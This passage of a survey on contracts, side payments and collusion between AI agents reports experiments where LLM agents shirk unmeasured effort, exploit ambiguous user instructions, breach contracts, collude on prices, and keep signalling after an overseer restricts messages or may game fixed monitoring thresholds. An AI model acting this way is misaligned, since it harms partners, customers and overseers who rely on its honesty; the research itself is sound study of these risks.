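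Under enforced contracts, agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but scored only 40% on a measure of efficiency. In the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too, the figures were 98% and 32%. The agents did what the contract required but put in less effort, which the contract could not measure. In versions of the games without the effort choice, efficiency was only 16 points below the maximum, a shortfall that was not statistically significant.

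Payoffs fell less than these efficiency scores might suggest. The comparison is with agents that had no contract and were told to maximise the group's payoff. Payoffs were 63% of what those agents earned in the prisoner's dilemma and 87% in the stag hunt.

The agents' instructions made a large difference. The table shows average efficiency for the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, under enforced contracts with hidden effort.

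| Instruction | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 39% | 32% |
| No such instruction | 87% | 82% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 100% | 98% |

Without an instruction to be selfish, the models mostly put in the effort, even though the contract did not reward it. They scored 89% in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew that nobody would enforce the contract, compared with 9% when they had no contract, so negotiating an agreement seems to have been enough without enforcement. But a company may well tell an agent that bargains for it to put the company's interests first, and the agents told to be selfish are the better guide to that case. Their efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from under 1% for GPT-4o to 61% for Gemma.

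A right that a contract grants can also defeat the contract's purpose. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines the hold-up problem, in which one side invests in something useful mainly to its partner, who then demands better terms. Suppose a seller can make a product for 20 and spend another 25 adapting it to a buyer's needs. The buyer values the product at 40 without the adaptation and 100 with it, and has an option to buy it for 60. If the seller adapts the product and the buyer uses the option, the seller makes 15 and the buyer gains 40.

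Now suppose the contract lets the buyer and seller renegotiate. Once the seller has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can decline the option and offer 30 instead. The seller may accept because 30 still covers the cost of making the product, but it loses 15 overall. The buyer has broken no term, yet the option has failed to protect the investment it was meant to encourage. A seller that expects this will not adapt the product. In the study's one-shot game, a renegotiable option did not protect investment between two LLM agents told to maximise profit, although it had raised investment in an experiment with people.

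Experiments have found much more outright breach of contract than use of loopholes. Sajja and Zimmermann report that LLM agents broke their catering contracts and took advantage of cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes. Nothing enforced these contracts, so the agents did not need a loophole. In a fishing game run by Huang and colleagues, a program enforced the agreed limit by cutting every catch down to it, but selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28% of rounds. As enforcement improves, agents trying to get more than their contracts allow will have to exploit gaps in the terms.

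Contracts can also fail because their terms are wrong. In the fishing game, the models often set limits far below what the lake could sustain. When a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. The fishers lost income because of these limits, even when they complied.

### Gaming taxes

Learning agents have also found gaps in rules they never agreed to. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which agents earn income over ten tax periods, and an AI planner sets a new tax schedule at the start of each. When the top tax rates were lower than the rates on smaller incomes, the agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax rate. They did this under both the planner's learned schedules and schedules based on an existing economic formula.

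Suppose an agent earns either 100 in each of two periods, or 200 in the first and nothing in the second.

| Tax schedule | Earns 100, then 100 | Earns 200, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 100, 10% above that | 80 | 50 |
| 10% on the first 100, 40% above that | 20 | 50 |

Earning unevenly lowers the tax by 30 under the schedule with the lower top rate and raises it by 30 under the other. This fits a later paper with the same title, *The AI Economist* (2021), in which agents used the strategy under some schedules but not under the progressive US federal one.

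The agents learned this strategy from reward alone, as the cleaner in the river example would have to. But the agents can't refuse the tax the way a responder can refuse a contract, so the simulation is only an analogy for contracts between agents. It is also unclear how far the agents defeated the tax's purpose, since the 2020 paper reports that the planner's policy remained effective despite their strategy.

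### Gaming words

Agents can also exploit contracts written in ordinary language, because a promise can have more than one meaning. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave language models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. One type of ambiguity came from words such as "some", which usually implies "not all" but does not strictly rule out "all". Other types came from sentence structure or from the power relations in the scenario. Closed models and the stronger open ones could recognise the ambiguity and use it to pursue the goal they had been given. Models that did so reasoned explicitly about the conflict between that goal and the user's.

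An agent with this ability could exploit a contract the same way. If it had promised a partner "some" of its chips, it could hand over one and claim to have kept its word. The tests show that models can exploit ambiguous wording, but they don't measure how often models would do so in an agreement with another agent. They involved a user's instructions rather than a contract, and the researchers supplied the conflicting goal.

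Vague wording caused a different problem in the coloured-tile game. Wyse and colleagues compared contracts in code with agreements in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted by rereading the whole negotiation at every turn. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an agreement in ordinary language.

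The ordinary-language agreements covered about as many tiles as the coded contracts, but the models made fewer trades after agreeing to them. When models refused a trade, they cited their contract 94% of the time if it was written in ordinary language and 74% of the time if it was written in code. They seem to have relied on agreements that did not cover everything they needed, so this is evidence of misplaced confidence rather than of agents exploiting the terms.

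### Gaming code

Writing a contract as code removes ambiguity about what it does, but the code may still allow things its programmers did not intend. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains hold billions of dollars, and that exploiting a flaw in one often causes an immediate, irreversible loss.

AI agents are already fairly good at finding such flaws. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a benchmark built from 541 real incidents. The best scores were 43.7% for exploiting flaws, 37.5% for detecting them and 23.4% for repairing them. The top agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these incidents, which would make the scores a poor guide to performance on new contracts.

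These attacks resemble loopholes because the program does what its code allows but defeats its developers' purpose. However, the attacker usually has not negotiated with the people who lose money, so the benchmark measures a skill that could be used against contracts between agents, not exploitation by a party to such a contract.

Agents that turn their agreements into code could also introduce loopholes in the translation. In the experiments with hidden effort, the models first agreed on a text, and the coding agent then wrote the program. Huang, Tharas and colleagues thought the translations looked good but had no measure of how well the code matched the text. If the two differ, the code prevails, and a party that notices first has a reason to keep quiet.

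## Designs that protect the parties to a contract

Clear wording and correct code only help with terms that the parties have already chosen. A designer can also set rules for how the parties choose terms, covering who proposes them, how much reward can change hands, who has to consent and how fast agents can bind themselves.

### Sharing the right to propose

Letting other agents propose contracts too could stop a sole proposer from taking the whole gain, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that it can make the outcome inefficient. An agent that expects a later offer from another agent may steer the game towards a state in which refusing that offer would give it a higher reward.

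Suppose agent 2 will make the offer in the prisoner's dilemma, but agent 1 can act first. Agent 1 can give up 0.6 in payoff to find another partner, which raises its fallback payoff from −2 to −1.2.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent 1 finds another partner | −1.8 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Agent 1 gains 0.2 and agent 2 loses 0.8. The remaining 0.6 is wasted, because the two agents end up cooperating anyway. If agent 1 were the only proposer, it would have no reason to spend the money, because a sole proposer's payoff depends on the responders' fallback payoffs, not on its own fallback payoff.

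The agents could avoid this waste if they could sign a contract before agent 1 started searching. Agent 2 would pay 0.5 to prevent the search, and both would gain. The danger therefore comes from moves that no earlier contract covers.

The example Christoffersen and colleagues use to show that contracts can be inefficient seems to overlook the possibility that an agent could sell its right to propose. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 keeps that right only while it cooperates and agent 2 defects. Suppose a reward loses three quarters of its value with each round of delay. If agent 2 refuses agent 1's offer, it gets −2 in the first round and then 0 per round as the new proposer, so it will accept anything worth at least −2. The inefficient contract can give both agents −1.5 per round, which is worth −2 to each. But agent 1 could instead propose that both cooperate in the first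 round and that agent 2 pay it 1 for signing. Agent 2 would again get −2 and then 0, while agent 1 would get 0 and then −2 per round, worth about −0.67. Agent 1 does better by selling the right to propose than by keeping it, so the example does not establish the inefficiency, although the general warning still applies when agents cannot make such a sale.

A lottery is a safer way to share the right to propose. The general version of the model allows the proposer to be chosen at random at the start. Only one agent then makes an offer, so the welfare theorem still holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would receive either 0 or −2, for an expected payoff of −1, the same as under an equal split. The contract would remain as one-sided as before, which matters if the agents meet only once. This is a theoretical result, which Christoffersen and colleagues did not test with learning agents.

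### Limiting transfers

Christoffersen and colleagues would rather limit transfers than add proposers, but they leave the details open. A simple cap does not work even in the prisoner's dilemma. A fine must exceed 1 to stop agents from defecting, but a signing payment of 1 already takes the responder's whole gain. Any cap high enough to secure cooperation therefore also allows the most one-sided offer.

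A designer could instead limit the net payment between the parties when everyone keeps the agreement. With a limit of 0.5, the proposer in the prisoner's dilemma would gain 1.5 and the responder 0.5, and the fine for defection could be as large as necessary.

The same limit would block useful deals in other games. In an earlier example, the first player can earn 1 by playing safe, or 0 by doing something worth 10 to the second player. The first player needs a payment of at least 1 to help, so a limit of 0.5 would cut the total payoff from 10 to 1. A limit of 5 would allow the deal and protect the second player, who could otherwise face a demand for the full 10. But if the second player makes the offer, it will pay only about 1 and keep nearly all the gain, so protecting the first player would require a minimum payment.

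Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how little reward agents need to share to resolve a dilemma. Before play, each agent commits to giving others a fixed proportion of its future reward. A game's self-interest level is the largest proportion that agents can keep while the actions that lead to the best outcome for the group are still dominant strategies. A high level means that cooperation is easy to achieve.

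The prisoner's dilemma shows how the calculation works. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2, whatever the other does. If each agent keeps a proportion *s* of its own reward and receives 1 − *s* of the other's, cooperating changes its payoff by

−*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 − 3*s*.

This is positive if *s* is below 2/3, so the agents have to exchange more than a third of their rewards. The table shows the game when each agent keeps 60%.

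| Actions of A and B | Original rewards | Rewards after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.2, −1.8 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better by 0.2 in both cases. Since the agents exchange equal amounts when both cooperate, they also split the gain equally. They decide only once, before the game, and do not have to list payments for every action in every state.

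In large groups, the method can require agents to share most of their reward. In the public goods game that Christoffersen and colleagues used, each agent can contribute up to 1 to a fund, which grows by 20% before the agents divide it equally. With *n* agents, each unit contributed returns 1.2/*n* to every agent. If each agent divides the reward it gives up equally among the others, an agent gains from contributing only if it keeps less than 1.2/*n* of its own reward. This limit is 60% with two agents and 30% with four. With eight it is 15%, so the agents are close to pooling everything. Willis and colleagues find that this problem depends on how the agents affect each other, and that in some games cooperation gets no harder as the group grows if rewards are transferred in the right pattern.

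The smallest transfer is also not always fair. In the game where helping is worth 10, the second player has to share only a little over 10% of its reward to make the first player help. The first player then gets about 1, roughly what it would get by playing safe, and the second keeps about 9. This game is not a social dilemma in the usual sense, because helping without payment would leave the first player worse off.

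### Letting the target make promises too

Limits on transfers offer little protection against extortion, because Column's threat in the game with Row requires a promise of only slightly more than 1. Letting Row make promises too seems more useful. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their two-player payment game, both players do at least as well as they would without payments. In the extortion example, which also has two players but where Row cannot make promises, Row ends with 7 instead of 10.

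Their proof explains the difference. Suppose payments left one player worse off than in the original game. That player could instead promise to return everything the other had promised, and promise no other payments. The learning agents would then earn their original payoffs, so the player would gain by switching. An outcome in which payments harm either player therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

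The proof assumes that both players can make promises, that each can match the other's, and that neither wants to change its promises given what the other has promised. In the extortion model, Column makes a binding offer and Row can only accept or refuse it.

The earlier example is an easy test of which of these differences matters. Column again demands 3 from Row and promises, if Row refuses, to pay Row 2 for playing Top. If Row can promise to pay Column 2 when Row plays Top, the two promises cancel out. Row then plays Bottom, Column plays Right, and both get 10 with neither paying the other.

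| What Row can do | Row's payoff |
|---|---|
| Only pay the fee or refuse | 7 |
| Bind himself to Bottom before Column's offer | 10 |
| Promise to return the 2 after Column's offer | 10 |
| Promise to return the 2, but Column can then promise 2 more | 7 |

Row therefore doesn't have to commit first. He needs a commitment that Column can see before she plays but cannot undo.

A common limit on promises can protect Row from Column's threat. Suppose neither player can promise more than 5 for any outcome, and Row promises to pay Column 5 if he plays Top. Column can offset this by promising him 5 for playing Top, but she can't promise more, so Bottom remains 1 better than Top for Row. If Column could promise 7, she would have 2 left after offsetting Row's promise, and her threat would work again. Kolumbus and colleagues give all players the same limit, but a poor user may not be able to promise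 as much as a rich one.

Row also has to keep his promise in place. But while Column promises nothing, Row's promise doesn't affect the outcome, and players in the model drop payments that bring them no long-run benefit. If Row dropped his promise, Column could start again. The theorem describes equilibria but does not show that one always exists, and Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how users would reach one.

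The theorem also allows very one-sided outcomes, since the right to make promises protects a player's original payoff but not a share of the gain. In one of the paper's prisoner's dilemmas, each player gets 1/3 if both defect. Player 1 can promise player 2 slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating and then defect. Player 1 ends with almost 5/3, while player 2 gains almost nothing. In another equilibrium the roles are reversed, and their total payoff is 1 instead of 2.

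### Requiring signatures

If Column's promise took effect only with Row's signature, Row would not need to cancel it. The economists Ellingsen and Paltseva extended Jackson and Wilkie's model of side payments to contracts that players can refuse. In the extortion example, Row could turn down both the fee and the promise of 2, so the game would not change and he would get 10.

Goranko and Turrini treat the right to reject an offer as an optional rule in their model of negotiation. They consider it realistic when players can communicate at length and lose little by negotiating, but not in every setting. If delay reduces the value that the players are bargaining over, so does each rejected offer.

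Some dilemmas can be solved without requiring the recipient of a promise to sign it. In one example, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Row first promises Column a payment of 2 for cooperating. Column then cooperates while Row still defects, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. Next, Column promises Row a payment of 2 for cooperating, and both cooperate and get 4. Each promise benefits both players, so neither would have wanted to refuse one.

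It also matters who must sign a contract. Suppose Column signs a contract with an outsider under which she forfeits 5 if she plays Right, unless Row has paid her 4. If Row does not pay, Left is Column's best action whatever Row plays, and he gets at most 5. If he pays, he is left with 6. Requiring only the parties to sign would not protect Row, because he is not a party to the contract. The contracts in the welfare theorem avoid this problem because every agent in the game has a veto.

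Restricting what payments can depend on would also stop this threat. The promises that Goranko and Turrini study depend only on what the recipient does. The payer owes the same amount whichever action it takes itself, so the promise cannot change which of its own actions it prefers. Column could not use such a promise to bind herself to Left, and if Row could also reject promises, she could not use one to push him towards Top. However, the restriction would also prevent a player from promising to pay a fine for its own defection.

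Signatures do nothing to prevent one-sided offers, since the welfare theorem already assumes that responders can refuse.

### Committing in small steps

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* offers a way to protect players who cannot veto each other's promises. It replaces one large commitment with many small ones. In each round of the protocol:

- Every player promises payments for any outcomes it chooses, up to a limit δ per outcome. It can promise the money to other players or promise to destroy it.
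- Everyone sees the promises, which are binding and add to those from earlier rounds.
- The players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

The paper illustrates the protocol with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If they choose differently, each gets −2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 always prefers A, so both choose A, although their combined payoff would be 7 if both chose B.

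With unlimited promises, player 1 could exploit this by binding itself to B. It would promise player 2 a payment of 3 whenever player 1 played A, and a payment of just over 1 if both chose B. Player 2's best reply would then be B, which would leave player 2 with about −2 and player 1 with almost 9.

Now suppose δ is 1, and player 1 promises player 2 another 1 for both choosing B in each of six rounds.

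| Rounds completed | Payoffs if both choose A | Payoffs if both choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 10, −3 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 8, −1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

After the sixth round, the players stop and choose B. If player 1 breaks off early or promises something else, player 2 votes to stop and both choose A, which leaves player 1 with 0 instead of 4. No single deviation can remove this punishment, because a player who switches from A while the other stays loses 2, and promises worth at most 1 cannot make up for that loss.

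The general theorem assumes that the original game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its action alone. This equilibrium must be non-degenerate, which roughly means that slight changes in the payoffs do not destroy it. For any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every player more than this equilibrium does, the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division, provided the limit δ is small enough.

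One of the paper's examples shows why this condition matters. Two players both get 5 in the original equilibrium, but player 1 would do equally well by switching to another action. Player 1 promises to destroy a tiny amount of its own reward in the original outcome, which makes the other action strictly better for it. It then ends the commitment phase and gets about 9, while player 2 gets about 2. Small steps do not protect player 2 here because one step is enough to change player 1's best action.

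The protocol works well in the game between Row and Column. If Column can promise only 0.1 in each round, Bottom is still 0.9 better for Row than Top after her first promise, so Row votes to stop and gets 10. The players can also do better than the original equilibrium, because Top and Right produce a total of 22 instead of 20. The theorem allows a division of 11 each, but also 10.01 for Row and 11.99 for Column. The paper suggests agreeing on a default, such as an equal division of the gain, in case the players cannot settle on a division themselves.

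Committing in small steps takes many rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could promise in every round to destroy another 0.1 of its reward if it defects alone. After 11 rounds, a lone defector would get −1.1, less than the −1 from cooperating. If both cooperate, neither destroys any of its reward, but they have to complete all 11 rounds first. Halving the limit on each step roughly doubles the number of rounds, and the paper gives no simple formula for how small the limit has to be.

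These results are theorems about rational players, and learners might struggle with the protocol. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is still the better action after the first nine rounds, so a learner gets no reward for completing them. If two learners each voted to continue half the time, both would do so ten times in a row in about one game in a million, even if they made the right promises. The paper argues that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned, but that is little evidence about agents that learn by trial and error. A designer would probably have to program the steps in advance.

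### Contracts and mediators with language models

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the broadest test of such mechanisms with LLM agents. Its contract variant combines shared proposals with signatures. Every agent drafts a contract, and the agents then vote on the drafts. Each agent may approve several, and ties are broken at random. Any agent can still reject the winning contract.

In theory, the vote could limit one-sided offers. If two agents each draft a contract that charges the other 0.9 and approve only their own, the random choice gives both an expected payoff of −1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If one drafts an equal contract instead, the other must either approve it or gamble on its own draft.

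The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to share the returns on another's investment, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. The researchers compared contracts with three alternatives. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. With reputation, players change partners but see a record of each new partner's behaviour. With a mediator, players can delegate their decisions to a program that follows a plan everyone can read.

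In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If one player delegates, the other then gets −1 by delegating too and −2 by defecting. The agents drafted and voted on mediators the same way they did contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include enough history. But the models cooperated much more under some mechanisms than others. On the earlier scale from universal defection (0) to universal cooperation (1), contracts averaged 0.80, mediators 0.70, and repetition 0.59. Reputation averaged 0.32 when players saw only their partner's record, and 0.23 when they also saw the records of earlier partners.

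When users in a simulated population gradually switched to models that earned more, payoffs with contracts, mediators and repetition all rose to at least 0.99. Contracts therefore had a clear advantage only while weaker models remained common. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, whereas agents usually accepted the winning contract.

The payoffs of individual models differ much more than these averages.

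| Model | Average payoff with contracts | Average payoff with mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Claude and both versions of Gemini earned almost the same with mediators, but Gemini earned about twice as much as Claude with contracts. This may be because contracts can transfer reward between players, including through signing payments, and mediators cannot. But Claude's average with contracts has a wide margin of error, and Claude may also have lost reward to partners that defected. A designer who cares about equal treatment might still accept the slightly lower average reward with mediators.

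In their main results, Tewolde and colleagues assessed draft contracts by how many votes they received and by whether they would make cooperation an equilibrium or a dominant action. Neither test compares the players' gains over their fallback payoffs, so the main results do not show how the contracts divided the gain. A contract with a signing payment of 0.9 could pass both tests.

The models may not have been checking for unequal terms either. A judge model checked their written reasoning for 15 possible justifications, and an aversion to unequal payoffs almost never appeared. A model told to maximise its own points still had reason to accept a contract that gave it a small gain and its partner a large one.

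## Designs that protect outsiders and close loopholes

Votes and signatures protect only the agents that have them. The two shops in the cartel example would both sign the agreement to keep prices high, but the customers who pay those prices have no vote or signature. Requiring consent doesn't close loopholes either, because agents accept a contract's wording before they know how the other side will use it. An agent that has already spotted a gap in the terms has an extra reason to sign.

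### Vetoes, compensation and hold-up

The most direct way to protect outsiders is to give them rights over the contract. Suppose two companies' warehouse robots, A and B, want to reserve an aisle for themselves. The reservation is worth 10 to them together, but they must first spend 4 on moving shelves. A third company's robot, C, would lose 4 by having to take a longer route. The plan raises the total payoff by 10 − 4 − 4 = 2.

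| C's rights | A and B together | C | Does the plan go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −4 | Yes |
| Compensation of 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Veto before the shelves move | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Veto after the shelves move | 0 | 0 | No |

The rows with a veto assume that the two sides split equally the gain that remains when they bargain. Once the shelves have moved, A and B have already spent their 4, so the remaining gain is 10 minus C's loss of 4, or 6. C would ask for 7, which is its loss of 4 plus half of that gain. A and B would end with 10 − 7 − 4 = −1, so they never start. This is the hold-up problem again, caused this time by an outsider's veto.

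If C lost 7 by taking the longer route, the plan would lower the total by 1. If C had no rights, A and B would still gain 6 together by going ahead, but requiring them to compensate C or giving C an early veto would stop the plan.

An early veto works best when there are few outsiders and they are easy to identify. Suppose A and B's plan would make four other robots lose 1 each, and each demands 2 for its consent. A and B would have to pay 8, which is 2 more than they would gain, so a useful plan fails even though no single demand is large.

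Compensation avoids this bargaining, but someone has to measure the loss. If C receives exactly what it loses, it has no reason to look for a shorter detour. If the payment depends on recorded delays, a robot may learn to queue at the aisle when it doesn't need to use it. A sum fixed in advance avoids both problems if someone can estimate the loss correctly.

Some outsiders should have neither right. A seller that could veto its customers' contracts with a cheaper rival would use the veto to prevent competition.

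There appears to be no experiment in which learning agents had to compensate an outsider or obtain its consent.

### Disclosing or banning side payments

A seller without a veto might still protect itself if it could see the payments between bidders. In the earlier second-price auction, the high bidder pays the low bidder to bid zero, then pays the seller nothing for the item. A seller that knew this could set a minimum price of 0.4 and recover most of the 0.5 it would have earned from truthful bids. It would need some idea of the item's value, because a minimum above 1 would prevent the sale.

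Disclosure can also help colluders. A public promise is easier to rely on than a secret one, and cartel members can use a public record to check that everyone has paid. Showing payments only to the seller or a regulator would reduce this risk.

A platform could instead ban payments only within its own system. Kolumbus and colleagues expect agents to trade outside it, for example on blockchains, and point out that regulators lack clear rules and effective tools for such cases. A ban would also block payments that help agents escape a prisoner's dilemma.

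Bidders can collude without paying each other. Suppose two bidders compete for two items, and each values a different item more than the other bidder does. Each can bid zero for the item the other values more. In a second-price auction, this costs them nothing because they would have lost those auctions anyway.

### Auctions that survive side agreements

A platform that cannot stop side agreements can look for rules that make them unprofitable. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a theory of such collusion-proof mechanisms in the late 1990s. In their models, the colluders have private information, so a side contract has to give each of them a reason to be honest with the others, and a designer can exploit that difficulty. The difficulty does not arise in the auctions that Kolumbus and colleagues study, because the users know each other's values.

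Computer scientists have studied a related problem in blockchains, where users bid to have their transactions included in the next block and the miner who assembles the block acts as the seller. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021), Tim Roughgarden defines an off-chain agreement as one in which users and the miner agree on what the users will bid and move money between themselves outside the official auction. He notes that such off-chain markets are already common on Ethereum.

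A second-price auction is vulnerable to these agreements. Suppose a block holds three bids, and the two highest bidders win and each pay the third bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, the miner earns 6. If the miner persuades the lowest bidder to bid 7.9 instead, the miner earns 15.8. The lowest bidder still loses and pays nothing, so the miner and that bidder can share the extra 9.8.

Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider mechanisms in which each user's bid is a single number, and impose two requirements:

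- If the miner follows the rules, bidding its true value is always a best strategy for each user, whatever the others bid.
- The miner and any one user can never increase their combined payoff by deviating from honest behaviour.

Any mechanism that meets both requirements, randomized or not, must always give the miner zero revenue. If the block has limited space, the only such mechanism never accepts any transaction.

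The proof for mechanisms without randomness lowers the bids to zero one at a time and shows that the miner's revenue never changes. The first requirement implies that a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose that bid is 5. The user's payoff is the same whether it bids 6 or 7, so the miner's revenue must be the same too. Otherwise the user and the miner would agree on whichever bid the miner preferred.

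Revenue cannot jump at 5 either. If it rose by 1 there, a user with a true value of 4.9 could bid 5, lose 0.1 and share the miner's gain of 1. If it fell by 1, a user with a true value just above 5 could profit by agreeing with the miner to bid just below 5. Lowering a bid to zero therefore leaves revenue unchanged. When all bids are zero, nobody pays anything, so the miner's revenue must also have been zero at the original bids.

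Limited block space also gives the miner and a user an opportunity to collude. Suppose a bid of 5 wins in some auction, and then more users arrive with values of 5.1 than the block can hold, so at least one of them loses. The miner can tell that user to bid 5 in place of the original bidder, and fill the block as if the other newcomers did not exist. The user gains at least 0.1, and the miner loses nothing because its revenue is zero either way.

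With unlimited space, a fixed price can meet both requirements if the system destroys ("burns") the payments. Miners can accept this because they also receive a fixed reward for each block, but an advertising platform that burned its revenue would go out of business. Running the auction jointly through a cryptographic protocol does not remove the zero-revenue limit, according to *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023).

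Chung and Shi avoid their impossibility result by counting a cost that the result leaves out. A false bid that loses today may win in a later block, and the bidder then has to pay. In their burning second-price auction, if a block holds bids of 10, 8, 3 and 1 and the top two win, the winners pay 3 each. The miner receives the sum of the losing bids, 3 + 1 = 4, and the system burns the other 2. If the third bidder raised its bid from 3 to 7, the miner would get 4 more. But the bidder might later pay 7 for something worth 3 to it, and this loss of 4 would cancel the miner's gain. If false bids cost less than this worst case, the auction has to pick its winners at random and accept fewer transactions.

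Another approach is to require only that the miner cannot raise its revenue by running a separate auction off the chain, as *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) does. A second-price auction that uses cryptography meets this requirement. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) shows that without cryptography, if the auction must also use no randomness and give users and miners reason to be honest, the only option is a fixed price with carefully chosen burns. This works only with unlimited block space and advance knowledge of demand.

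These results cover deals between the seller and bidders. Chung and Shi leave out deals among bidders because blockchain users come and go and have trouble finding each other. This reasoning does not apply to automated bidders for advertising, because they may meet in millions of auctions an hour.

The tests also cover only some commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach describe an attack in which one user makes a commitment that secures a place in the next block for almost nothing and forces the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit and the miners lose. The attack works on Ethereum's fee mechanism, which Roughgarden had found to be immune to off-chain agreements when blocks are large. It requires some congestion, and the highest user valuations must not be far above the middle ones.

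All of this work is theoretical. No experiment appears to have tested disclosure rules or side-agreement-proof auctions on learning bidders that can pay each other.

### Monitoring and fining language models

Experiments with LLM agents have tested the more familiar remedy of detecting and punishing collusion. The agents had not signed binding contracts with each other, so the results apply only indirectly to contracts that harm outsiders.

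In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could message each other. In some sessions, an overseer model read the messages, and the sellers' instructions warned that colluders would lose their licences. If the overseer found serious collusion, it limited every later message to five characters. In some sessions, the sellers' chief executive also messaged them, threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were too low.

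| Average trade price | No threat from the chief executive | Threat from the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | $90.52 | $96.26 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $96.16 |

The overseer lowered prices by about $4 but had almost no effect on sellers under pressure to profit. Some of those sellers may have held out for high prices individually rather than colluding. After the limit on messages took effect, sellers kept signalling with single characters, such as a downward arrow for lower prices.

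Fines worked better in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two LLM firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each specialising in one. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
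|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it. In the third condition, a program monitored the market and imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. Each round, the firms also received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover it, so the fines may not explain the whole effect.

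The program checked for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same measures to rate collusion, so firms that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would have looked more competitive. One condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index of at most 0.65. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so a firm with 77% of a product's sales would meet that condition (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds.

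The penalty rule requires that the chance of punishment times its cost at least equal the gain from colluding for one round. If the gain is 100 and the chance is one half, the penalty must cost the firm 200. But if the firms collude for five rounds before the program acts, they gain 500, and the penalty must be 1,000. In runs with any enforcement, the first penalty or warning took effect after about five rounds on average.

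*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in a pricing game between two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1. On its price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With a prompt that tended to produce high prices, the index was 0.569 without regulation, 0.242 with a warning that a regulator was watching, and 0.080 with penalties that grew as overcharging continued. The agents did not know about the penalties and saw only their reduced profits.

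Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect. It brought the index to −0.367, measured against a new competitive price that accounted for the third seller. Part of that effect comes from ordinary competition rather than the breakdown of collusion. Garra ran each combination of prompt and remedy only seven times and calls the results exploratory.

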